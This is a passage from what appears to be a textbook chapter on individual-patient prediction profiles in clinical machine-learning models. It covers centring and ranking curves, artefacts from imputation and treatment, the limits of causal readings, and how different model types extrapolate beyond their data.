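When many curves start at different heights, differences in shape are hard to see. A centred curve removes the starting height by subtracting the prediction at a chosen value z*:

centred h(z) = h(z) − h(z*)

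Centring the curves at a reference value z* makes them all pass through zero there. Goldstein and colleagues found that the lowest or highest value in the data makes the clearest plots. For a single patient, the patient's own value seems more useful, because the curve shows the change from the actual prediction. If we centre A's and B's profiles at a creatinine of 1.2, they reach +0.364 and +0.205 in risk at 4.0, but coincide in log-odds. In *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)*, Molnar centres the cervical cancer curves at age 14, the youngest in the data. For most women, the curve stays near zero until about age 45, then rises. Centring removes the original level of risk, though, and a 5-point rise may mean something different for a woman at 2% than for one at 40%.

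A derivative curve plots the slope of the profile at each value of the chosen input. If that input has no interactions, the derivative curves of all patients are the same. Where the curves differ, the input's effect depends on the patient's other inputs. For X₃ in the simulation, the curves differed mostly between −0.025 and 0.025, around the jump. The derivative curves for A and B are the same flat line at 0.6 in log-odds, but they differ in risk.

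Goldstein and colleagues used both displays with a random forest trained on 332 Pima Indians, 109 of whom had diabetes. They plotted the results in log-odds against the thickness of the skin fold over the triceps, a rough indicator of obesity. The average curve rose with thickness, but many people with thick skin folds had flat curves, and others had curves that rose far more than the average. The slopes varied most just above a thickness of 30. The highest curves belonged mainly to younger people, for whom the effect of a thick skin fold was an extrapolation.

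Their procedure smooths each curve before estimating slopes. The smoothing is necessary for trees, but it spreads a jump over a range of values, so the height of the derivative near a step depends partly on the amount of smoothing. Molnar considers derivative plots slow to compute and rather impractical. For a single patient, the original curve with a sensible grid shows most of the same information.

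### Ranking inputs by how much the profile moves

A model with 40 inputs gives 40 profiles per patient, and most of them will probably be dull. *Ceteris-paribus Oscillations* describes a way to put the interesting ones first. For each input, take the vertical distance between the profile and the patient's actual prediction at every grid value, ignore the sign, and average:

oscillation = (|h(z₁) − f(x)| + … + |h(z_k) − f(x)|) / k

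A flat profile scores zero. The score has two main versions. One gives each grid value the same weight, and the other averages over the values of the patients in a dataset, so common values count for more.

The choice matters for skewed inputs such as creatinine. With an evenly spaced grid from 0.5 to 9.0, A's oscillation is 0.43. In the invented training data from the previous section, 900 of 1,000 patients have a creatinine below 2.0, where A's curve stays close to the dot. Averaged over all 1,000 patients' values, the oscillation is below 0.12. The 0.43 comes mostly from values that few patients have, so averaging over patients' actual values is the better default for laboratory results.

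The chapter's example is a random forest's prediction of whether Henry, a 47-year-old passenger on the Titanic, would survive. The equal-weight version of the measure gives 0.337 for gender, 0.169 for the number of siblings and spouses aboard, 0.167 for age and 0.143 for class. Weighting the average by the distribution of the data lowers the relative importance of family size, because few passengers had many relatives with them. Gender has only two values, and Henry's own contributes nothing to the average, so the score is half of the actual difference in predicted survival probability, which is 0.674. The measure is useful for deciding which profiles to open first, but it omits the direction of the change, and the scores do not add up to the prediction as SHAP values do.

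### Bends that come from the handling of data

Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016), in *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*, show a curve of predicted risk against blood glucose. They expected risk to rise with glucose, but the curve had a valley at the average value. The valley appeared because many patients had no glucose result and the missing values had been filled in with the average. At that value, the model had therefore learned the risk of patients without a test.

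Their curve was a partial dependence curve, which averages the individual patients' profiles. The average can dip only where at least some of those profiles dip, so the same artefact appears in single patients' curves.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, found a similar dip in a model of deaths in intensive care. The input was the P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood. Clinicians often skip the measurement when a patient seems well oxygenated, and 60% of patients had no value. The missing values had been replaced with the mean of the measured ones, 323.6, which on its own indicates impaired lungs. At about 323 the predicted risk dropped to the level of patients with healthy lungs, then rose again.

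In a purely additive model, this dip appears in every patient's profile. The dot for a patient who never had the test is at the bottom of the dip, so the curve seems to imply that slightly better oxygenation would raise the risk. The more serious problem is that the model predicts too low a risk for a patient with a measured ratio of 323. Overall accuracy barely falls, because the prediction is right for the 60%, so the usual performance figures barely reveal this error.

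Flat stretches can have the same origin. In a pneumonia dataset that Chen and colleagues examined, heart rate was missing for 91% of patients and was entered as zero. No patient had a value between 38 and 125. Across that gap the model's curve was flat and added 0.22 to the log-odds, while a heart rate of zero subtracted 0.04. The profile of a patient with a normal heart rate of 80 would therefore show a lower predicted risk at zero, which taken literally means no pulse.

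Chen and colleagues tried two more sophisticated ways of filling gaps, which estimate each missing value from the patient's other inputs, but neither solved the problem. Both gave patients without a P/F measurement values that were too low, which reduced the predicted risk of people whose lungs really were poor over a range from 0 to 800. Both also produced many small spikes in the curve for urea. Tree-based models are prone to learning such spikes, unlike models that enforce smoothness. But if 60% of patients sit at one wrong value, enforcing smoothness will probably spread the error over the neighbouring values.

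The location of the bend is the best clue. Chen and colleagues built a detector for unusually sharp spikes at an input's mean, and it flagged 4 of the 13 continuous inputs in the intensive-care data. For a single profile, one can add the input's mean and median in the training data to the grid and check whether the curve has an odd shape there. Without those points, a coarse grid may miss a narrow dip.

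### What one-input curves miss

Separate profiles for two inputs don't show how the prediction changes when both inputs change together. In the example of the two multiplied inputs, an observation where both are 0 has two profiles that are flat at 0, yet setting both inputs to 1 gives a prediction of 1. A clinical model could likewise predict added risk only when two drugs are taken together. For a patient who takes neither, the profile for each drug's dose would then be flat.

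Even without interactions, the changes in risk from two inputs don't add exactly. Setting A's creatinine to 4.0 raises the predicted risk by 36 percentage points, and setting A's age to 80 raises it by 7. Doing both raises it by 46, not 43. The changes in log-odds do add exactly, since 1.68 + 0.40 = 2.08.

A surface can show in full how predicted risk varies with two inputs together, but a 20-input model has 190 pairs of inputs, and computing every surface at 101 values per input would take almost two million predictions for one patient. Redrawing the profile at a few values of a second input, such as patient A's creatinine curve at ages 50, 70 and 85, takes far fewer predictions. This works best when a clinician already suspects that two particular inputs interact.

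With hundreds or thousands of inputs, there are too many plots to inspect, even if they are tiny and sorted by the oscillation measure. Individual curves can also be uninformative. Suppose a model uses the average of 24 hourly blood pressure readings. Raising one reading by 24 mmHg raises the average by only 1 mmHg, so all 24 profiles are nearly flat even if blood pressure dominates the prediction. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* deals with a similar problem in the light spectra of distant planets, where neighbouring wavelengths tend to rise and fall together. Its method shifts a group of neighbouring wavelengths at once, most at the centre and less towards the edges. For the blood pressure model, we could similarly raise several consecutive readings together and plot the predicted risk against the size of the shift.

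## Does the curve show what would happen if the patient's value changed?

A profile shows what the model would predict for a patient whose record contained a different value. It usually does not show what would happen to this patient if a treatment changed the value, which is what a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know.

The invented model gives patient A a risk of 55% at a creatinine of 4.0 and 18.5% at 1.2. Dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, could bring A's creatinine down to near 1.2. But the model learned the 18.5% from patients whose creatinine was 1.2 because their kidneys worked, and A's kidneys would be as damaged as before. Creatinine is mainly a sign of kidney trouble and does little harm itself. Dialysis may well help A by removing fluid and other substances, but the profile doesn't show how much.

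*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives a simple example of the same gap. A teacher can estimate from a student's grade how many hours the student studied, because studying raises grades. If the teacher adds a few points to the grade, the estimate goes up, but the student has not studied any longer.

Changing an input can even move the prediction in the opposite direction from the real effect. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, fitted models of ten-year cardiovascular risk to the records of 4 million people in the UK. Their example patient is Jane, a 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140 mmHg. An ordinary prediction model gives her a risk of 17.68% if she is recorded as taking blood pressure drugs and 15.32% if she is not. If Jane treated those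 figures as advice, she would avoid drugs that reduce cardiovascular risk in trials.

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, found the same reversal in a New Zealand model developed from the records of over 400,000 people. For one woman who smokes and has a systolic pressure of 120, it predicts a five-year risk of 11% with blood pressure medication and 8% without.

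### Why the prediction can move the wrong way

The likely reason is confounding, which occurs when something affects both the input and the outcome. Doctors prescribe blood pressure drugs to people who have had high blood pressure, and past high blood pressure also raises cardiovascular risk. The New Zealand model did not include past high blood pressure as an input, so it could capture that effect only through other inputs, including the medication.

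Suppose that, among people whose blood pressure is normal today, those with past hypertension all take the drug, which lowers their risk from 12% to 9%. Those with no such history don't take it, and their risk is 5%. A model that has the drug as an input but not the history will predict 9% for people on the drug and 5% for people off it. Both predictions are correct for these groups. But if someone stopped taking the drug, their risk would rise from 9% to 12%, while the model's two-point curve falls from 9% to 5%.

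More data of the same kind would only make the 9% and 5% more precise. A more flexible algorithm would not help either, because the history would still be missing. Good accuracy on new patients is therefore no evidence that a profile has a causal meaning.

### When a causal reading is justified

Zhao and Hastie begin by noting that the partial dependence curve, which averages everyone's profiles, has the same formula as the back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from observational data. Here, the causal quantity is the average risk people would have if someone set everyone's input j to z. Whether the partial dependence at z equals that risk depends on the model and on the inputs that stay fixed. If it does, one patient's profile also has a causal reading, in which h(z) is the average risk that people with the same other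 inputs would have if someone set their input j to z. This is still an average over people who may differ in ways the inputs don't record.

Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for reading the curve causally. The model must predict well, so that it is close to the real relationship. The analyst needs enough medical knowledge to draw a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, and to check the fixed inputs against it. The analyst also needs a suitable plot, such as the profile or the partial dependence curve.

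The check on the diagram is that no fixed input is a consequence of the varying input, and that the fixed inputs together block every back-door path. A back-door path is a route between the varying input and the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the varying input. In the blood pressure example, the path runs from the drug back to past hypertension and then to heart disease, and holding past hypertension fixed would block it.

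The intensive-care model whose predicted risk dipped at a P/F ratio of about 323 does not meet the requirement for a good model. The dip came from how the developers filled in missing values, so it has no medical meaning under any causal diagram.

The New Zealand model leaves a back-door path open. Adding inputs does not always close such paths, because how people enter a dataset can also create an association. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss covid-19 prediction models built from phone-app data. Suppose that people who exercise little and people with symptoms are both more likely to use the app. Then users who do exercise will more often have joined because they feel ill, and a profile over exercise would rise even if exercise had no effect on infection.

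The remaining failure occurs when a fixed input is a consequence of the input being varied. For example, a model of covid-19 deaths, fitted to the records of more than 17 million UK adults, gave current smokers a lower risk than non-smokers. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policy-makers at first took this to mean that smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its shielding policies. The model also had respiratory disease as an input. Smoking causes respiratory disease, so comparing smokers and non-smokers with the same respiratory disease status leaves out some of the harm. The comparison may also make not smoking look riskier than it is, because a non-smoker with respiratory disease must have it for some other reason, perhaps a genetic one, which could itself raise the risk of dying from covid-19.

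Holding a consequence of the input fixed is sometimes useful. Zhao and Hastie distinguish the total effect of an input from its controlled direct effect, which is the effect that remains when its consequences are held at chosen values. In data on Boston housing, prices are higher further from the city's employment centres, but the individual curves slope downwards with distance. The plausible explanation is that people pay more to live close to work if crime and everything else are equal. With weight as the input and blood pressure held fixed, a profile could at best show the part of the effect that does not pass through blood pressure, but a patient deciding whether to lose weight will want to know the total effect.

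Few profiles over laboratory values are likely to meet these conditions. Creatinine, urea, potassium and blood pressure influence one another, often within hours, and a typical model uses them all as inputs. Some of the inputs held fixed will be consequences of the one that varies, and some common causes, such as how ill the patient looked to the admitting doctor, will be missing from the data. Without a specific argument to the contrary, it is safer to assume the curve is not causal. Zhao and Hastie, who are more hopeful than most about causal readings, still say these plots should not replace a randomised trial or a carefully designed observational study.

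### A risk curve that falls because of treatment

Treatment can change a curve so much that the sickest patients appear safer than moderately sick ones. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, looked for this pattern in four datasets. One covers pneumonia patients at 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The other three are successive versions of MIMIC, a database of intensive-care patients at a single hospital system, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospitalizations.

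For each dataset, they trained an additive model of mortality using boosted decision trees, which can represent sudden jumps. Because the model is additive, every patient's profile for an input has the same shape, in log-odds, as the model's curve for that input. They refitted the model on 100 random resamples of the data to see which details of the curves were stable.

They then searched the curves automatically for two oddities, jumps and peaks. They tested each possible jump by replacing it with a short straight line and checking how much worse the altered curve fitted the outcomes. They found peaks by looking for places where the curve changed from rising to falling. They ignored valleys, which occur naturally when a healthy middle range has danger on both sides.

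APACHE II, a standard score for the severity of illness in intensive care, assigns more risk as creatinine rises. In the newest MIMIC data, the learned risk instead peaks at about 3.5 mg/dL (the text gives a range of 3 to 5) and then falls, the most striking peak of any input. Read as a forecast, the curve would imply that a patient with a creatinine of 4 would be safer if it rose to 8.

Lengerich and colleagues attribute the fall to treatment. Both APACHE II and SOFA, another intensive-care score, have a threshold at 3.5 mg/dL. In the same data, use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, rises sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. If doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively and the treatment works, recorded mortality can fall as the underlying disease gets worse.

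The next table shows the mechanism with invented numbers. Treatment halves the risk at every level of creatinine, and doctors use it more as creatinine rises.

| Creatinine | Risk if untreated | Risk if treated | Share treated | Risk in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 38% |
| 6 | 48% | 24% | 50% | 36% |
| 8 | 52% | 26% | 90% | 29% |

Higher creatinine raises the risk for both treated and untreated patients, yet the last column peaks at a creatinine of 4. A model that doesn't have treatment as an input would learn the risks in that column, and its predictions would be accurate as long as doctors kept treating patients the same way. But if a hospital used those predictions to decide who needed treatment, it would give a patient at 8 lower priority than a patient at 4, even though the patient at 8 has a 52% risk without treatment.

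Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight combinations of treatment benefit and doctors' behaviour. When doctors strictly follow a badly placed threshold, the recorded risk jumps there, but if they follow it loosely, the jump spreads into a hump like the one for creatinine.

Sodium shows a similar pattern in all three versions of MIMIC. The learned risk rises above the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L but starts to fall at 150, where doctors give more water and electrolytes, and is lower for patients above 155 than for patients at 145. Some other oddities have faded over the decades, including a steep rise in risk with blood urea nitrogen and jumps at the ages of 50, 55 and 60. Changes in care could explain this, but so could changes in the hospital system's patients and record-keeping.

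The evidence that the fall in the creatinine curve does not reflect biology is much stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of it, including treatment. The match with dialysis use is suggestive but inexact, since risk is highest between 3 and 5, where dialysis use has already risen once. Patients with a creatinine of 8 may also differ from other patients in ways that lower their risk. Many people with long-standing kidney failure live with values that high, and they may enter intensive care for less deadly reasons than someone whose kidneys have just failed. The model also includes urea, so some of the danger of kidney failure may appear in the urea curve instead. The team says that establishing a causal link between thresholds and outcomes will require prospective studies.

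*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives an older example. Models trained on pneumonia patients predicted a lower risk of death for those with a history of asthma. Hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

### When the input is a randomised treatment

The causal reading is much better justified when the input is a treatment that researchers assigned at random. Goldstein and colleagues drew individual curves for 156 patients in a depression trial who had received either cognitive therapy, a form of one-to-one counselling, or the antidepressant paroxetine. The model used the treatment and 37 patient characteristics to predict each patient's score after 15 weeks on the Hamilton scale, where lower scores mean less depression. Each patient's curve had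 only two points, the predicted scores on cognitive therapy and on paroxetine.

The average curve was flat, as though the choice of treatment made no difference. The individual curves rose for some patients and fell for others, with predicted differences from −3 to +3 points. This range is clinically significant and covers almost 20% of the spread in observed scores. The model generally predicted better results with cognitive therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones.

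Random assignment closes every back-door path into the treatment, including paths through unmeasured variables, because chance alone determines who gets which treatment. Characteristics recorded before treatment also cannot be consequences of it. The trial's design therefore satisfies the check on the causal diagram, and we only need to check whether the model is good enough.

The evidence that married people do better on cognitive therapy is thin. The model explained about 40% of the variation in scores, but in the same patients it was trained on. A flexible model with 38 inputs and 156 patients can fit a good deal of noise, so some of the spread from −3 to +3 is probably noise. The visual test, in which viewers picked the real plot out of 20, supports some interaction between treatment and the other characteristics, but it does not establish that marital status, one of 37 candidates, is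 the one that matters. A study of new patients, with treatment again assigned at random, could settle the question.

Randomisation protects only the treatment curve from confounding. A profile over age or income from the same model would be as open to confounding as one from ordinary hospital records. Even a confirmed difference between married and unmarried patients would not mean that getting married changes how someone responds to paroxetine.

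### Models built to answer what-if questions

The broader aim, called prediction under intervention, is to estimate a patient's risk under each treatment they might receive. The simplest method applies a trial result to an ordinary prediction. *Association between change in cardiovascular risk scores and future cardiovascular disease* gives the example of a 65-year-old with a 10% risk who starts a statin and lowers their LDL cholesterol by 1 mmol/L. Trials suggest multiplying the risk by 0.78, which gives 7.8%. The method needs a reliable estimate of the effect, which is often unavailable for several lifestyle changes made together.

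A more integrated approach fixes the drug's weight in the model at a value from trials and fits the other weights around it. Using this approach, Sperrin and colleagues estimate Jane's risk at 12.79% with blood pressure drugs and 17.25% without, so the drugs now lower the prediction. But if Jane takes the drugs and returns three months later with her blood pressure down from 140 to 120, the same model predicts a risk of 11.05%, although the drugs have only had the effect that the first prediction assumed. The new prediction counts their benefit twice, once through the drug's weight and again through the lower pressure.

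They solve this by always entering Jane's blood pressure from before treatment. The refitted model then gives 13.01% with the drugs and 17.54% without, at both visits. This gets hard to manage when several treatments affect several inputs, so they also built a version with two parts. An ordinary prediction model gives Jane's starting risk of 16.88%, and causal estimates from published trials and reviews give the effect of each change. For example, each 1 mmHg increase in systolic pressure multiplies the rate of cardiovascular events by 1.025.

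With this version, Jane's predicted risk is 13.49% if drugs bring her blood pressure to 130 and 10.74% if they bring it to 120. A plot of these predictions against blood pressure would look just like a profile. But its slope comes from estimates of what lowering blood pressure does, whereas an ordinary profile's slope comes from comparing people who happened to have different pressures.

The two-component model can also let several inputs change together. If Jane reduces her body mass index by 5 units and her non-HDL cholesterol falls by 1 mmol/L, her predicted risk is 12.80%. If only her body mass index changes, the same published effects give about 15.3%. A profile over weight would also leave out the contribution of the fall in cholesterol, because it holds cholesterol fixed.

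These models need strong assumptions. One is that two treatments that change an input by the same amount have the same effect on the outcome through that input. This is plausible for blood pressure but clearly false for creatinine, which can fall because the kidneys recover or because the patient is on dialysis. Sperrin and colleagues also assume no benefit from lowering systolic pressure below 120 mmHg, in line with UK treatment targets.

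Their main accuracy checks assumed that the imported treatment effects were correct. When they tried a method without that assumption, the two-component model appeared miscalibrated, and the treatment effects they estimated from the records were in the wrong direction. They reasonably suspect confounding in the records, but this leaves the accuracy of the what-if predictions largely unproven.

### Risk calculators as what-if tools

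Users of an ordinary risk calculator can make the same mistake as readers of a profile, because they can change an input and watch the risk move. Developers sometimes encourage this. van Geloven and colleagues describe a head and neck cancer model whose developers suggested using its personal risk estimates in discussions of smoking and drinking. The training data came from UK Biobank, a research database that only 5.5% of invited people joined, so selection may account for part of the association with lifestyle. *Applications and implicit assumptions in dementia risk scores* reports a similar confusion in research using LIBRA, a dementia risk score. Many applications were about whom to treat or how well a treatment would work, and predicting dementia does not necessarily answer either question.

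Some calculators do estimate treatment effects. *Using SCORE2 with a risk chart or online calculator* names U-Prevent for cardiovascular disease and PREDICT for breast cancer (unrelated to the New Zealand model). These calculators may look like ones that only predict risk, so users need to find out whether a treatment's effect comes from trials or from the prediction model's weights.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for prediction models in general. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can harm patients through the decisions it prompts and still rank their risks well afterwards. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the claim that non-causal models are futile at best, because these models are meant to estimate a probability, not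 the effect of changing a risk factor.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues are right about the purpose, and a good estimate of risk is useful for planning care. But a patient's risk can be low because of treatment. QRISK3, which UK doctors use when deciding on statins, was developed without accounting for people who started statins during follow-up. Its prediction for someone may therefore be low partly because similar people later took the drug.

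### Using the curve to audit the model

A profile does show correctly how the model responds to an input, so it is useful for finding what the model has learned before anyone relies on it. In the pneumonia project that found the asthma pattern, neural networks were more accurate than logistic regression, but the team judged them too risky for patients and used logistic regression instead. They knew how to repair the asthma problem but had no good way to find out what else the networks had learned.

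Profiles would have helped reveal this pattern, even in a black-box model, because a developer could have changed asthma from "no" to "yes" in a few patients' records and seen the predicted risk fall. Caruana and colleagues later found the pattern by looking at the curves of an additive model of 14,199 pneumonia patients. They noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and suspected that these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care. A developer can delete or redraw such a term in an additive model, but usually has to retrain a neural network. If the developer only drops asthma, related inputs such as wheezing may carry part of the same pattern.

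Clinicians will usually learn most by checking whether the curve goes in the medically expected direction. If it doesn't, the next step is to plot how often patients at each value received the relevant treatments, as Lengerich and colleagues did with dialysis. It also helps to check how the developers handled missing values and how many patients had values in the range where the curve looks wrong, since a fall at the end of a curve can come from a lack of data.

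This kind of audit catches only errors that make the profile look medically implausible. If treatment had flattened the creatinine curve without making it fall, the profile would have looked plausible and still understated the danger of leaving a patient untreated.

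## What does the curve show at the ends of the range, where few patients had such values?

Near the ends of the range, a profile depends less on patient data and more on how the model's formula extends beyond the values most patients had. Plotting software draws the same solid line at a creatinine of 1, where the training data may include hundreds of patients, and at 8, where they may include none, so the line doesn't show where data are sparse.

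### What twelve patients can settle

In the invented training data, 900 of the 1,000 patients have a creatinine below 2.0 mg/dL and only 12 have one above 4.0. Suppose 135 of the 900 died, and 6 of the 12. The observed risk in the large group is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 17%. In the small group it is 50%, with an interval of about 25% to 75%. One more death among the 12 would have raised that estimate to 58%.

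A curve could therefore pass through 30% or 70% in this range without contradicting the data. There is even less evidence for patient A, who is 70, because the 12 patients differ in age. Their creatinine values may also leave large gaps. For example, if 11 of them have values between 4.0 and 6.0 and the twelfth has the maximum, 9.0, the data contain no patient near 8.0.

Any model will still predict a risk there. A decision tree sorts patients into groups called leaves and predicts the average outcome in each leaf. If its only leaf above 4.0 holds these 12 patients, it predicts 0.50 at 8.0, while the logistic model predicts 0.93. Neither model learned its figure from patients at 8.0. The tree uses the death rate of patients who mostly had values between 4 and 6, and the logistic model extends a line fitted to all 1,000 patients.

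Longer training would not settle which is right, because training reduces the error on the training patients, and the function's shape where there are no patients does not affect that error. Aboutaleb, Danaf and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities*, conclude that extrapolation is arbitrary unless the analyst restricts the function. Their example is demand for a product at prices outside the observed range. A parabola may fit the past data better than a straight line, but an economist would extend the falling line, because in theory people buy less when prices rise. A doctor could supply a similar assumption about creatinine, such as that worse kidney function never lowers risk, but most developers train their models without one.

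### How each type of model continues the curve

Every type of model has an assumption of this sort built into its form, whether or not anyone chose it. The table shows how the common types would continue A's profile. The slopes for the spline and the network are invented, and both curves start from the logistic model's risk of 0.55 at a creatinine of 4.0.

| Model | Shape beyond the data | A's predicted risk at 8.0 |
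|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Straight in log-odds | 0.93 |
| Restricted cubic spline | Straight in log-odds beyond the outer knots | 0.80 if the slope there is 0.3 |
| Tree, random forest, boosted trees | Constant beyond the last split | 0.50 for the single tree above |
| Neural network with ReLU units | Eventually straight in log-odds | 0.86 if the final slope is 0.4, 0.35 if it is −0.2 |
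| Gaussian process with a common kernel | Back towards the prior mean | Towards 0.50 if the prior mean is zero in log-odds |

In the logistic regression, the weight of 0.6 applies across the whole range, so each extra 1 mg/dL multiplies the odds by 1.8, whether creatinine goes from 1 to 2 or from 8 to 9. At a creatinine of 15, patient A's predicted risk would be 99.9%. The line keeps climbing on a log-odds axis, though on a probability axis it flattens near 100% and can look like the plateau of a tree model. The straight line can also be wrong at the low end, because a very low creatinine can be a sign of muscle loss in a frail patient. The real risk may therefore rise again at low values, where the predicted risk keeps falling.

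A cubic spline is a chain of curved pieces that meet at points called knots. According to *Non-linear relationships in clinical research*, these curves tend to behave erratically before the first knot and after the last one, so analysts commonly force them to be straight there. *Modeling non-linear relationships in epidemiological data* gives the same remedy because the tails contain little data. If the last knot in the invented data is at the 95th percentile, one straight line has to fit all 50 patients above it, 38 of whom have a creatinine below 4.0. The straight end is a sensible precaution, but it isn't evidence that risk rises at a steady rate.

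In a decision tree, a split at a creatinine of 4.0 sends values of 4.1, 8 and 80 down the same branch. Random forests and boosted trees combine many trees, so their curves are flat above the highest creatinine split in any of them. For a patient whose creatinine is outside the range of the training data, the model in effect uses the nearest value in that data, as Shen and Meinshausen (2023) explain in *Engression*.

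The plateau usually begins well before the most extreme observed value, because software often requires a minimum number of patients in each leaf. If the minimum is 10, the last possible split in the invented data is at about 4.4, the 99th percentile. A single tree's curve must then be flat from 4.4 to 9.0, even if every patient above 6 died.

**Neural networks.** Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero below some threshold and rise in a straight line above it, so the network's output is made up of straight pieces. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) note in *Exactness at Inference* that each unit in a network with one hidden layer adds at most one bend. After the last bend, the output continues along the same straight line indefinitely.

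Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on curved functions and found that the predictions became straight almost immediately outside the training range. They also proved that this happens quickly for very wide two-layer networks, along lines that start at the origin. The proof usually doesn't cover a profile, which changes one input and keeps the rest at the patient's values, and so rarely follows such a line. But a profile of any ReLU network must eventually become straight, because the network has a finite number of linear pieces.

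The slope of that final piece can be wrong, even when the true relationship is straight. Shen and Meinshausen cite earlier work showing that two networks can match perfectly on the training range and give very different predictions beyond it. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, networks extended straight relationships well if the training data covered all directions, but did much worse if one input never varied or took only values of one sign.

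If a risk model's log-odds follow a sloped straight line far enough, the predicted risk approaches 0% or 100%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU classifiers almost always become highly confident far from their data. *Know Your Limits* (2020) covers the case closest to a profile, in which a single input becomes more and more extreme. Under mild assumptions, the network's uncertainty settles at a fixed level instead of growing.

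Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, tested whether a model's uncertainty can be used to detect extreme inputs. Their models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using 21,139 stays from one database and 38,072 from another. They picked one of 588 inputs at random, multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and checked whether the model's uncertainty distinguished the altered records from the originals. They repeated this for 100 inputs. For most models, the larger factors made detection worse than random guessing, because their predictions became more certain on the corrupted records. No living patient has a laboratory value 10,000 times too high, but a misplaced decimal point can easily make a recorded value 10 times too high. A predicted risk of 99% at the end of a curve therefore doesn't show that there is good evidence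 for the prediction.

A network built from tanh units eventually levels off at both ends, because each unit does. The behavior of a network built from GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, is harder to predict. Rocha and colleagues found that one diverged from the true function at both ends, although the shape of a single GELU unit, nearly straight on one side and nearly zero on the other, suggests that the network should flatten at one end.

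A Gaussian process starts from a default prediction, the prior mean, and adjusts it using the outcomes of similar patients. A function called the kernel sets how much each patient counts. With common kernels, this influence fades with distance, so the prediction returns to the default far from all patients. If the default is zero in log-odds, the predicted risk drifts towards 50%. For a patient like A, whose risk is already near 50% at the edge of the data, the curve would look like a plateau. At the low end, where the risk might be 10%, the curve would turn upwards for no medical reason.

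### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN is one of the newer tabular foundation models. Its developers train the network in advance on many synthetic datasets. A user supplies a table of past patients and the new patient's data, and the network returns a prediction without further training.

How such a model continues a curve depends on that advance training. *From Tables to Time* (2025) explains that TabPFN-v2 was trained on synthetic datasets, each split at random into rows to learn from and rows to predict. The outcomes to predict therefore usually fell within the range of those already given. This did little to teach the network how to continue a trend, so its predictions stay within or close to the range of outcomes it has been given.

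*TabPFN* (2025), a statistical study of the model, reports an experiment in which TabPFN was given 11 or 31 noisy points from simple functions on the interval from −1 to 1 and made predictions as far out as ±4.5. Outside the data, its predictions stayed roughly at the level of the last observed outcome, while those of a Gaussian process fitted to the same points soon returned to zero, its prior mean. TabPFN's margins of error were wider outside the data than within it, but for a parabola its 95% intervals contained the outcome only 43% to 68% of the time.

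TabPFN v2.5, a later version, follows trends better. *TabularMath* (2026) tested nine tabular methods on tables generated from school arithmetic problems, with some outcomes beyond the training range. On those outcomes, TabPFN v2.5 had a median R² of 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. No other tabular method had a positive median. TabPFN v2.5 still gave the exact answer only 7.8% of the time, and the tree ensembles, which cannot predict above the training maximum, did so at most 0.2% of the time.

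These results are only indirect evidence about a risk curve, because arithmetic has no random variation and predicting a number is a different task from predicting the probability of death. They suggest that the end of a TabPFN profile could change when a hospital updates the software, even if its patient data stay the same. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which tests nine such models on healthcare and financial data, points out that developers build them assuming that new cases resemble the training data.

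Predicting where training data are sparse is much easier than predicting where there are none. Another experiment in *TabPFN* put five-sixths of the training points in the lower half of an input's range and one-sixth in the upper half, then reversed the proportions for testing. With 500 or more training points, TabPFN generally predicted more accurately than a method designed for this kind of shift. But with 500 points, the sparse half still had about 83, while the invented data have 12 patients across more than half of the input's range.

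### Straight or flat?

The data may not determine how a curve continues, but we can compare which kinds of continuation tend to be less wrong. Shen and Meinshausen compared several on the same data. In their illustration, the true relationship is a cubic curve and the models are trained only on inputs between −2 and 2. The linear model fits a straight line and misses the bend. The forest's curve becomes flat at the boundaries. A neural network with 100 hidden units fits the training data almost perfectly, but its curve continues in an arbitrary direction beyond them.

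They also ran 590 tests on real data from fields including climate science, biology and public health, each using one variable to predict another. In each test, they trained the models only on data from one side of a cut-off between the 30th and 70th percentiles, then tested their predictions on the other side. The table shows how often each method's squared error was well above that of the best method in the same test.

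| Method | Error more than 30% above the best | Error more than double the best |
|---|---|---|
| Engression | 12% | 3% |
| Linear regression | 34% | 11% |
| Neural network (squared error) | 41% | 25% |
| Quantile regression forest | 62% | 28% |

Engression, Shen and Meinshausen's own method, assumes that random variation affects the input before the curve is applied, so that some people with a measured value of 4.0 respond as though theirs were 4.5. If that is true, outcomes at the edge of the data contain information about the curve beyond it.

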